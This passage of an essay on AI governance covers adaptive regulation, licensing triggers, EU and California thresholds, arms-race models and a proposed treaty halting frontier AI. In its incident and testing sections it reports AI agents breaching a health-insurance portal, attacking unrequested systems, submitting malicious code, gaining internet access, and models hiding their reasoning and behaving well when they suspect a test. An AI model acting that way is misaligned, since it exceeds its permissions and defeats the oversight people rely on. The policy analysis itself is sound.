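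Analysts first agree with the people affected on the goals, the available measures, the main uncertainties and a computer model that connects them. They run a proposed policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, then search the results for conditions that the failures have in common. They revise the policy to deal with those conditions and run it again. They want a robust policy, one that does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

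In an early application, RAND researchers compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, both together and neither. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, and they chose 1,611 sets of values that all reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000. The resulting forecasts of emissions in the middle of this century still differed by up to a factor of ten. Combining the tax and subsidies was robust both when the researchers counted the futures in which a policy did well and when they used minimax regret.

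A much smaller invented example shows how this might work for AI. Suppose that a parliament makes developers test their systems for a dangerous ability, and wants a licensing rule to take effect before any system has that ability in full. Let *W* be the number of months between the first detectable sign and the full ability, *T* the months between tests, and *R* the months regulators need to respond. In the worst case the sign appears just after a test, so the licence is sure to arrive in time only if

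*T* + *R* ≤ *W*.

Nobody knows the warning time *W*, the response time *R*, or whether the tests will detect the ability. Four warning times (3, 6, 12 and 24 months), three response times (2, 6 and 12 months) and two test outcomes (the tests work or they do not) make 24 possible futures.

| Version of the rule | Futures in which it works | Main cause of the remaining failures |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every six months | 5 | Slow tests, slow response, tests that miss the ability |
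| Monthly tests | 7 | Slow response, tests that miss the ability |
| Monthly tests and a response within two months | 12 | Tests that miss the ability |
| The same, plus compulsory incident reports | 21 | A three-month warning combined with tests that miss the ability |

More frequent tests help only a little. It helps more if Parliament gives regulators their powers in advance, so that they can always respond within two months. In every remaining failure, the tests miss the ability, so the last version adds incident reports as a second source of evidence, with the assumption that they reveal the ability halfway through the warning time.

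Success in 21 of 24 futures does not mean that the rule has an 87.5 per cent chance of working, because nobody has established that the futures are equally likely. An analyst could make the same rule look poor by adding many futures with short warnings. The description of where the rule fails is more useful. People who disagree about how likely a three-month warning is can still agree that the rule would fail if one occurred, and can discuss what fixing that would require.

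### Adaptive pathways and a rule for AI

In 2013, the Dutch researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published a planning method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways, which planners have used in the Netherlands' national programme for flood protection and water supply. Planners first identify the conditions under which a policy would stop meeting its goal, called its adaptation tipping point. They then use scenarios to estimate when those conditions might arrive. For each policy, they work out what could replace it, and they draw the possible sequences on a diagram that resembles a metro map.

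In a teaching example, planners aim to keep an imaginary river navigable for at least 98 per cent of the year as the climate changes. They choose small-scale dredging for now. They keep open the options of heavier dredging or smaller ships, and start early on anything those options require, such as finding places to dump the soil.

A plan of this kind also specifies signposts to monitor and triggers, the signpost values at which the next step begins. A good signal arrives early enough for the next policy to take effect and produces few false alarms or misses. The outcome that planners care about is often a poor signal. Extreme floods and droughts, for example, are too rare to reveal a trend. AI disasters would be a poor signal for the same reason, and waiting for them would also mean allowing the harm to occur.

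Suppose the goal is to prevent the release of AI systems that could break into well-defended computer networks without human help, unless independent experts have checked the safeguards. A duty to test and report is enough while no system can do this. The duty reaches its tipping point when a system can, because reporting the danger does not stop the developer from releasing the system. The plan might have three stages.

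| Rule in force | What regulators monitor | When they tighten it | When they relax it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing duty: developers test new systems and report the results | Results on simulated networks, reports of real attacks | A system reaches the agreed level of ability | Progress stalls for several years |
| Licence: no release until outside assessors approve the safeguards | Break-ins despite safeguards, the quality of network defences | Approved safeguards fail repeatedly | Defenders can reliably stop such attacks |
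| Halt: no training of more capable systems | Research on better safeguards | (No further stage) | New safeguards pass independent tests |

The trigger for the licence has to lie below the dangerous level, because a licensing system takes time to set up. Suppose that testers measure a system by the longest attack it can complete, in hours of work for a human expert, and that the danger begins at 40 hours. If the measure doubles every *d* months and the government needs *L* months to introduce the licence, the trigger should be

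40 × 2^(−*L*/*d*) hours.

If the measure doubles every six months and preparation takes a year, the trigger is 10 hours. If progress then speeds up and the measure doubles every three months, a 10-hour trigger gives only six months' notice, and the trigger should have been 2.5 hours. A government that had already passed the licensing law and needed only two months to activate it could wait until about 25 hours, even at the faster pace. It would then be less likely to impose a licence on developers whose systems never became dangerous.

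Adaptive pathways suit problems that change slowly compared with the time people need to carry out a decision. That is usually true of rising seas, which give planners decades, but may not be true of AI. The formula above also assumes a steady trend, but an AI system's ability could suddenly jump past both the trigger and the danger level between two tests.

Published work on AI has so far mostly borrowed the ideas without building the models. *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, a LessWrong post, recommends generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that would work in almost all of them. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes a framework for ministries, courts and other public bodies that is meant to remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. Certain AI abilities or patterns of incidents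 would automatically trigger stricter access controls, independent review or suspension, and officials would review the arrangements every three or six months. Xavier acknowledges not having tested the framework empirically.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies robust decision making to the safety policies of AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each named levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards, so they already use triggers. Mengesha argues that these policies mostly cover how each company will prevent a disaster, and say little about how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. For example, a model might copy itself out of a laboratory without becoming any more capable, and nobody would have agreed beforehand how serious that was.

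Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies file plans for a set of scenarios. Each plan would state what would prompt the organisation to act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority could then find gaps and conflicts before a crisis, and an organisation that failed to act on its own trigger might forfeit a bond. Mengesha accepts that companies would probably resist, because precise promises limit their freedom later. The registry's value would also depend on the quality of its scenarios, but a conflict between two filed plans would be useful to know about even if neither scenario happened.

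### Two proposals for adaptive regulation

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (September 2026) recommends adaptive regulation as the default for all emerging technologies. Regulators' knowledge of such technologies soon goes out of date, so periodic review works better than a single decision. The paper treats regulation as a kind of technology with its own benefits and side effects, an idea the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener set out in 2004.

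Two features of new technologies complicate this default. The first is extreme outcomes, good or bad, which the paper calls tail risks and opportunities. Regulators cannot wait to learn from a catastrophe, so they should specify the extreme outcomes in advance and use scenarios to imagine how they might happen. The second is "reactive" risks, which arise when a technology or its operators respond to a rule by evading it or fighting back. Regulators then need ways to cope with harm as well as prevent it.

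*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) describes how companies might react to AI laws that sort systems into risk categories. A company might split a high-risk system into parts that each fall below the threshold, or leave the risky step to a customer. The regulator would then see high compliance while the harm continued elsewhere. This is a good reason to review whether a rule has reduced harm as well as whether companies have obeyed it. Advice to cope with harm that regulators fail to prevent cannot apply to extinction, however. For the worst outcomes, governance still depends on prevention, and on scenarios written by people who may not think of the right one.

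Winter and Bullock propose a more specific programme, "radical optionality", which is to build the capacity to regulate now and hold off on heavy restrictions. This capacity takes years to build, and they assume that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years. They also assume that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it, and that a technology of such military importance will eventually need some government oversight.

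Most of the measures Winter and Bullock propose concern information and skill. Developers would report test results and security measures to the government, publish what they could without revealing secrets, and later submit to outside audits. Employees who told an agency about a serious danger would have legal protection even if their employer had broken no law. Governments would test models themselves, pay enough to hire experts, and help companies protect their models from theft, because a government cannot usefully delay the release of a system that a foreign power has already stolen. Winter and Bullock would also let American states keep their AI laws until Congress decides what should replace them. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it would be unlikely to correct a premature ban on state regulation.

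They think the burden on companies would be slight. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months. The government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

Their objection to strict precaution applies less to versions of precaution that weigh costs and benefits, which they accept may be compatible with their own approach. They also argued in April 2026 that a treaty against frontier development had no realistic chance in the near future, so even people who want one should support radical optionality in the meantime. This argument about feasibility is sound, but it doesn't settle whether preparation would be enough.

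Winter and Bullock answer four objections. The first is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that most of their measures give officials information rather than the power to forbid anything, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. The second objection is that flexible rules bypass democratic debate. They reply that an unprepared government is more likely to take drastic and undemocratic steps in an emergency.

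The third objection is that a government might use its new capacity to entrench itself or punish opponents. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their programme because of this risk. They cite a dispute over a contract negotiation in which they believe the US Department of War abused its powers to punish Anthropic. The last objection is that private bodies could do the regulating. Winter and Bullock reply that someone still has to license those bodies and compel companies that refuse to cooperate.

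The reply about supervision by elected politicians is the weakest. When Bullock (2026) published a summary of the essay in July, one reader pointed out that the US Supreme Court had just ruled that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Such political control may restrain an overzealous agency, but it also makes it harder to keep expert staff, the core of the programme, from one administration to the next.

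Cost also matters more than Winter and Bullock claim. They argue that, given what is at stake, a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being useless would still be worth its cost a thousand times over. This is true only if the measure would bring a large enough improvement when it did work. In Jones's model, for instance, the best safety budget was sometimes zero because spending achieved too little. The measures Winter and Bullock propose are cheap enough to be justified despite this objection, but "almost unlimited" spending is not.

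A more serious gap is that the proposal for radical optionality does not specify when a government should stop preparing and start restricting. It refers to the point when it "becomes clear" that regulation is necessary, but under deep uncertainty some people may see the danger years before others do. Another reader of Bullock's summary called this the harder problem. Radical optionality needs something like the triggers in the three-stage plan, because without them a government may wait until restrictions no longer help.

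### Revision clauses in existing law

Winter and Bullock recommend "if-then" rules and definitions that an agency can update. They illustrate the need for updates with California's SB 1047, a bill vetoed in 2024 that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, the legislature would have had to pass another bill to change the $100 million threshold.

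The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is easier to update. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and gives its developer extra duties, if training the model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) compares this with the 10²⁶ operations at which Biden's executive order required reports. The European Commission can change the EU threshold, or add other measures of ability, without a new law, though the European Parliament and the member states normally have three months to object.

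A threshold of this sort needs regular revision because developers learn to do more with less computing power. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations by using about 1.25 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. Eventually, changing the number is not enough, so *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, recommends that lawmakers provide for replacing the measure itself as well as its value. The EU can do this only in part because, as Winter and Bullock point out, the Act fixes the model as the thing to regulate. They add that it is often unclear whether someone who modifies a model has made a new one.

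The EU AI Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Developers that sign the code write a safety framework and a report on how each model complies, and they send some of this material to the EU's AI Office. The office can encourage revisions to the code without amending the Act. Its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026).

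Most of the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI were due to take effect on the same date, but in June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a separate amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendment also simplified the duties of smaller organisations and added restrictions on sexual deepfakes made without consent, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains. The Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

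The Omnibus shows that the EU can both loosen and tighten its rules within a year, but it is a poor example of adaptive governance because no agreed evidence about risk triggered the change. The European Commission announced the revision in the autumn of 2025, before the Act was fully in force. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) reports that commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mainly bought time without solving this.

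SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, mostly requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to follow them. Winter and Bullock note that its extra protection for whistleblowers covers only employees who work on such risks. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it instructs the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to this and other definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The legislature must still enact any changes, which preserves democratic control but slows updates. The EU made the opposite choice for its computing threshold.

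Any fixed threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes copying bank regulation, where supervisors can require banks to hold more capital during a boom. An index would track how quickly the leading laboratories' systems were improving, using tests of dangerous abilities and scores on long practical tasks. Requirements would tighten when progress surged and relax when it slowed, and developers would find it harder to avoid them by timing their releases.

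A moving threshold can make it harder for several parties to cooperate. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change in which players had to contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. When they did not know exactly where the danger began, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. Companies and states might likewise hesitate to restrain themselves if they did not know at what point the others would do the same. A compromise would be to publish the formula for the threshold in advance and let only its inputs change.

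### How quickly people responded in 2026

Even a well-chosen trigger is useless if regulators hear the news too late. A series of incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, gives some idea of how long the news takes to reach them. The dates come from Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

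| Date in 2026 | Event | Later step | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and June | Most of 19 cases in which OpenAI's agents misbehaved | OpenAI had published all 19 by 16 October | Up to five and a half months |
| June | An OpenAI agent breaches a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | The Australian government learns of it in September | About three months |
| July | In a British government test, an Anthropic model submits malicious code to a real software project | The institute publishes its investigation in October | About three months |
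| 29 September | American AI companies sign a voluntary accord with Trump | Six companies must hire outside auditors by 31 December | Three months |

The response inside a company can be much faster. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it can now stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This speed helps little if three months pass before anyone gives the order.

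In the Medicare case, the delay was between the breach and the affected government hearing about it. If systems' measured ability doubled every three months, as in the faster version of the earlier example, it would have doubled during the delay. Better monitoring would shorten the delay if OpenAI was slow to notice the breach, and a legal reporting deadline would help if it was slow to tell anyone. SB 53 requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

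These few cases are a biased sample because they exclude incidents that nobody has discovered, so the true delays may be longer. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, and officials might move faster in a real emergency. Rules in other fields don't depend on this. Mengesha points to the International Health Regulations, which require states to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and to the standard scale for nuclear incidents, which saves officials from arguing about how serious an event is while it is still happening.

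### Tests as warning signs

Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, so most proposals for AI triggers depend on tests before release. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tying safety rules to the first demonstration of a dangerous ability, since wide use may come much later. Governments would need access to systems before release, as well as people able to assess them. The paper advises planning for the shorter plausible timelines, on the grounds that unnecessary testing facilities would do far less harm than an unexpected danger.

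Tests are becoming less reliable as signals, however. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what that reasoning reveals when they do write it out. Models also recognise more often that they may be in a test. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its behaviour is little evidence of how it will act elsewhere.

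Suppose that one system in ten is dangerous and that a test never flags a safe system. If the test catches 90 per cent of dangerous systems, a system that passes has about a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the test catches only 30 per cent, that chance is about 7 per cent, not much lower than the 10 per cent before the test. The regulator sees a pass in either case. If the test became worse at catching dangerous systems, a trigger based on failed tests would be activated less often even as the danger from systems that pass grew.

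Regulators can reduce this problem by using several signals that do not fail together, such as computing power, incident reports, whistleblowers and outside experts' attempts to make a system misbehave. Computing power is a weak guide to what a system will do, but a model cannot change that measurement by behaving well.

Legislators could also let the loss of evidence trigger stricter rules. In the three-stage plan, the licence requirement would then begin either when a system reached the agreed level of ability or when independent testers reported that they could no longer measure that ability reliably. This would give developers a strong reason to keep their systems easy to test. They could fairly object that they might face restrictions even though nobody had found anything wrong with their systems. The clause would place the burden of proof on developers for as long as the tests remained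 unreliable.

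## What binding international oversight of AI would involve

A country can write excellent triggers into its licensing law and still be at the mercy of developers elsewhere. Suppose that five countries have developers able to cause a global catastrophe, and that the risks are independent. Four of the countries regulate strictly and reduce the chance of a catastrophe from their own developers to 1 per cent each. The fifth does nothing, and its developers carry a 20 per cent chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

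1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.8 ≈ 23 per cent.

If the four strict countries eliminated their risk, the total would fall only to 20 per cent, whereas halving the risk in the fifth would bring it below 14 per cent. Further regulation would do most good in the country with the weakest rules, where the other four governments cannot legislate. Anthropic's Dario Amodei reasons the same way about companies, warning that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

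A large market gives a government some influence abroad. According to allAfrica, French President Emmanuel Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they can sell in a market. This requirement might work on companies that want foreign customers, but it would do little about a system that a company or an army uses only internally.

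### How competition undermines national rules

Competition also puts a country at a disadvantage if it is strict while others are not. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which helps prevent a catastrophe. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of them into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects to lose from the arrival of AGI.

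An invented example reproduces this pattern. Each of *N* firms has the same budget and spends a share *x* of it on speed. Its chance of winning is proportional to *x*, and if it wins, its system causes a catastrophe with probability *x*. The winner gains 100 if its system is safe, while a catastrophe costs every firm 100. If each firm chooses the best share for itself given what the others do, all of them choose

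*x* = (*N* − 1)/(3*N* − 1),

and each has an expected payoff of 100 × [(1 − *x*)/*N* − *x*].

| Firms in the race | Share spent on speed (also the chance of catastrophe) | Expected payoff for each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 |
| 10 | 31% | −24 |

In a race among five firms, each expects to lose 14. A firm that left would expect to lose about 27, because the other four would still expose it to a catastrophe. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, suggests that this is why some AI executives call for regulation while spending billions on the race. Common rules would relieve the pressure to race on all of them, though critics suspect the executives have other motives.

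Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to a slower, safer course, because its rivals then slow down too. In the two-firm example, if one firm commits to spending 10 per cent on speed instead of 20, its rival's best reply is to cut its own share to about 15.5 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 20 to about 13 per cent, and both firms are better off. With five firms, the same commitment hardly works. The other four cut their shares only from 29 to 27 per cent, and the firm that halved its share expects to lose 16 instead of 14. If all five halved their shares together, each would expect to gain about 3. A country that restrains its own developers while most of their rivals are abroad is in much the same position as the one firm of the five that slows down alone.

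In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but below the critical number of firms it also makes AGI safer, because the firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a race between two or three firms. Policies that help in some circumstances include industry consolidation and a cautious public developer. The model shows how a self-defeating race could arise, but nobody has measured whether there are currently more firms than the critical number.

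### A treaty to halt frontier development

The most restrictive detailed design comes from Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, presented at a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would stop developing more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing systems.

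The draft treaty would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act and a hundredth of the one in California's SB 53. By the middle of 2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the treaty's limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and smaller ones would not. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10²³ operations. The coalition could exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

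To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to move every group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities, or to declare the facilities where the chips already are. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, anyone evading the limits with unmonitored chips would need about a week for a run of 10²² operations and about two years for a run of 10²⁴.

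More efficient training would gradually weaken these limits, as it would the EU's threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, an ability that had required 10²⁴ operations would require about 3.7 × 10²², and the same 16 chips could produce it in 27 days. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may alone have provided about two years of such progress. The treaty would therefore also ban research into more efficient training and better AI chips, although Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Without this ban, the chip limit would eventually have to be low enough to cover home computers.

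A new technical body and the two leading powers, the United States and China, would share the work of checking compliance. Inspectors from both countries would have to be present at any training run that needed approval, and either side could refuse it. Each country would also keep gathering its own intelligence. People who reported violations could claim asylum abroad.

Under the treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a state accused of a breach would have five days to explain itself. The treaty's executive council, at first just the United States and China, could then demand closer monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb AI facilities, including those of countries that never joined. Safeguards against misuse of this power include a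 ban on annexing territory and a later review by the council.

The draft allows some adaptation. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the computing limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Review conferences would meet every three years. Either leading power could block any amendment, which protects the limits from impatient governments but also makes them hard to relax if the danger proves small. A state could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

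The same veto weakens enforcement against the two countries that matter most. A surprise inspection requires the council's unanimous consent, so as the draft is worded, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would then have to rely on its own spies and the threat of retaliation.

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would sacrifice useful AI, give up America's lead, impose losses on industry and investors, and risk leaks of sensitive information during inspections. They also say the political will for it does not exist, so they describe a possible route in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and better communication, then exchange confidential information about their most important systems and notify each other of large training runs. The two countries would accept the limits only after testing their inspection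 methods. Restrictions could end after alignment researchers (who try to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) had years of success and governments had brought misuse under control. The early stages resemble the preparation that Winter and Bullock favour, so governments could start on them before deciding whether they want the halt.

### Prohibitions, speed limits and framework treaties

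Tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence alone. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The statement does not propose an inspectorate, penalties or a procedure for deciding when either condition has been met. The ban would leave more room for ordinary AI than the draft treaty. However, nobody can tell before training whether a system will be superintelligent, so a treaty that banned only superintelligence would be very hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues limit computing power for this reason, although they would prefer to limit abilities directly. Because experts disagree so widely, requiring consensus could also keep the ban in place for a very long time.

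In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he wants to slow AI development without stopping it. He says that AI had begun to advance much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage within a year or so.

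Amodei's plan has three steps, though he does not insist on their order. Companies would first let outside evaluators work among their staff, with access much like an employee's. Anthropic has already begun this step. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democracies would seek agreement with authoritarian states, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

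The legislation Amodei proposed in November would make some oversight of AI binding under national law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and control over the whole industry's pace. As Stanton reports, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed private bodies would test the model. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block the model's release, internal use or training, under a fixed procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that American states could exceed in most areas. States could then tighten those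 rules without waiting for Congress, but only Congress could relax the minimum.

The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without people. It could take the form of a waiting period before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted an experimental waiting period of 14 days, and it also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. If a company trained a new model every six months and would otherwise use it for research immediately, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 8 per cent. That might be long enough to notice an obvious danger, but it would not slow the industry much.

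Amodei's waiting period is easier to define than the speed limit Koh and Sanguanmoo derived, because a regulator would only need to know when training ended and what the company did next. A speed limit for the whole industry would require someone to decide how to measure progress and how much to allow, and Koh and Sanguanmoo left both questions open.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, asks for the means to slow AI down but does not call for a slowdown, so it sets no limit that anyone could breach. Agreement on the means may be easier to reach because people can support having them while disagreeing about when to use them. For them to work internationally, though, governments would still have to agree on who may order a slowdown and how each government would know that the others had complied.

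Singapore has suggested the loosest of these designs. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly in September that governments should "explore all options", including a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, compares this with the UN's climate convention, a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions. States usually add specific obligations to such a treaty later, through separate agreements. Balakrishnan thinks it is too late for a halt because of great-power rivalry and the money at stake, but he wants testing before deployment, clear limits on autonomous systems and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He also suggests an institution that would do for AI some of what existing bodies do for telecommunications and nuclear technology.

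A framework convention would bind the states that joined it, but its first obligations might be little more than duties to cooperate and report. It would have no fixed limits for inspectors to enforce and no agreed penalties. That vagueness would make the convention easier to sign and extend. The danger is that governments would spend years negotiating the parts that mattered while AI continued to advance.

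### What inspectors could check

Inspectors can check hardware much more easily than software or ideas. Frontier developers need thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make, and the data centres that house these chips are large and use a great deal of power. The table gives Scher and colleagues' assessment and adds the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes.

| What to check | What people can do now | What they may miss |
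|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Track power use, gather intelligence, inspect sites | Facilities inside secret military bases |
| Number and location of chips | Follow the supply chain, keep registers, count chips on site | Older chips that nobody tracked, small clusters |
| What the chips are doing | Give inspectors continuing physical access | Activity at sites they cannot enter |
| Training methods | Read the code and data before a declared run | Runs that nobody declared |
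| A company's safety practices | Place evaluators among its staff | Other developers, flaws that the tests do not reveal |
| Research on algorithms | Interview researchers, follow their employment, protect informants | Small teams using ordinary computers |

Having the chips themselves report their activity would be less intrusive than physical access. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that devices secure enough to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Weaker versions might be ready within months. A strict treaty would depend on physical access until the secure devices exist, so governments that want the option of one have a reason to fund this research now.

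Research would be much harder to police than chips. The leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, of whom hundreds may be essential, so intelligence agencies could follow many of them. But one person can remember a new method, and if it needed far less computing power than present methods, inspectors monitoring large data centers could miss its use elsewhere.

Embedded evaluators can see what a visiting inspector would miss, such as a company training a model in a way that conflicts with its own safety policy. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks for similar reasons. However, embedded evaluators cannot prove that a model is safe, since models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Foreign governments also learn little from this arrangement unless they trust the evaluators or can send their own.

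Even good inspections need time to work. Suppose that inspectors have a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering a secret project. If the project takes *m* months, the chance that they find it before it finishes is

1 − 0.9^*m*.

That is 72 per cent for a 12-month project but only 27 per cent for a three-month one. A state with thousands of chips in declared data centres could seize them and break out of the treaty quickly. Scher and colleagues recognise this danger but would leave the chips in use to make their plan more acceptable. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if everyone destroyed their AI chips and dismantled the supply chain.

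### What governments and companies have agreed so far

At the UN General Assembly in 2026, 135 world leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues. But none of the arrangements in the following table imposes a binding limit on frontier development.

| Arrangement | What it provides | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Independent scientific advice | No |
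| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first held in July 2026 | A forum for all countries | No |
| Declaration led by Finland and Norway, September 2026 | A call for binding government oversight of frontier models | No |
| US–China hotline, September 2026 | A channel for reporting AI incidents | No, a political arrangement |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Company promises on controls and audits | No, voluntary |
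| Bridgetown call, November 2026 | A request to begin talks on a common framework | No |

The declaration led by Finland and Norway makes the strongest demands. Garekar reports that more than 20 countries and the European Union signed it, and that it calls for governments to oversee AI internationally instead of letting companies regulate themselves. The signatories have not yet created this oversight.

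The framework that Guterres requested at the Bridgetown summit would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent oversight of advanced models. He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses so countries could learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's formal call to action dealt mostly with investment in poorer countries' ability to build and test AI.

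The hotline is narrower but involves the United States and China, the two governments whose cooperation matters most. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to establish it. It could shorten delays like those that followed several incidents in 2026, if both governments use it. It does not limit what either government may build, and it provides no way to verify what they tell each other.

The standards in the White House accord include independent audits and protection against AI systems gaining unauthorised access. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the accord as "morally binding", with four layers of controls and the possibility of federal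 legislation later. A moral obligation would not count as a binding rule in the sense used here, because a company that breaks it faces no penalty. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), the accord's message to the companies includes "police yourselves".

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December under an accord reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Standards for their internal controls and reviews by their boards are to follow in January. Published audit results would give governments some evidence about whether voluntary promises work. The accord is voluntary and purely American, but Congress could give it legal force and other countries could copy its standards.

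### Cheating and the fear of falling behind

Many people doubt that rival powers would keep a strict agreement. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also see how much they could gain by leading. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND, supports this worry with a game-theory model of the United States and China. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but in the basic version of the model they sabotage each other. Powerful new weapons and the chance of a pre-emptive strike make the rivalry worse.

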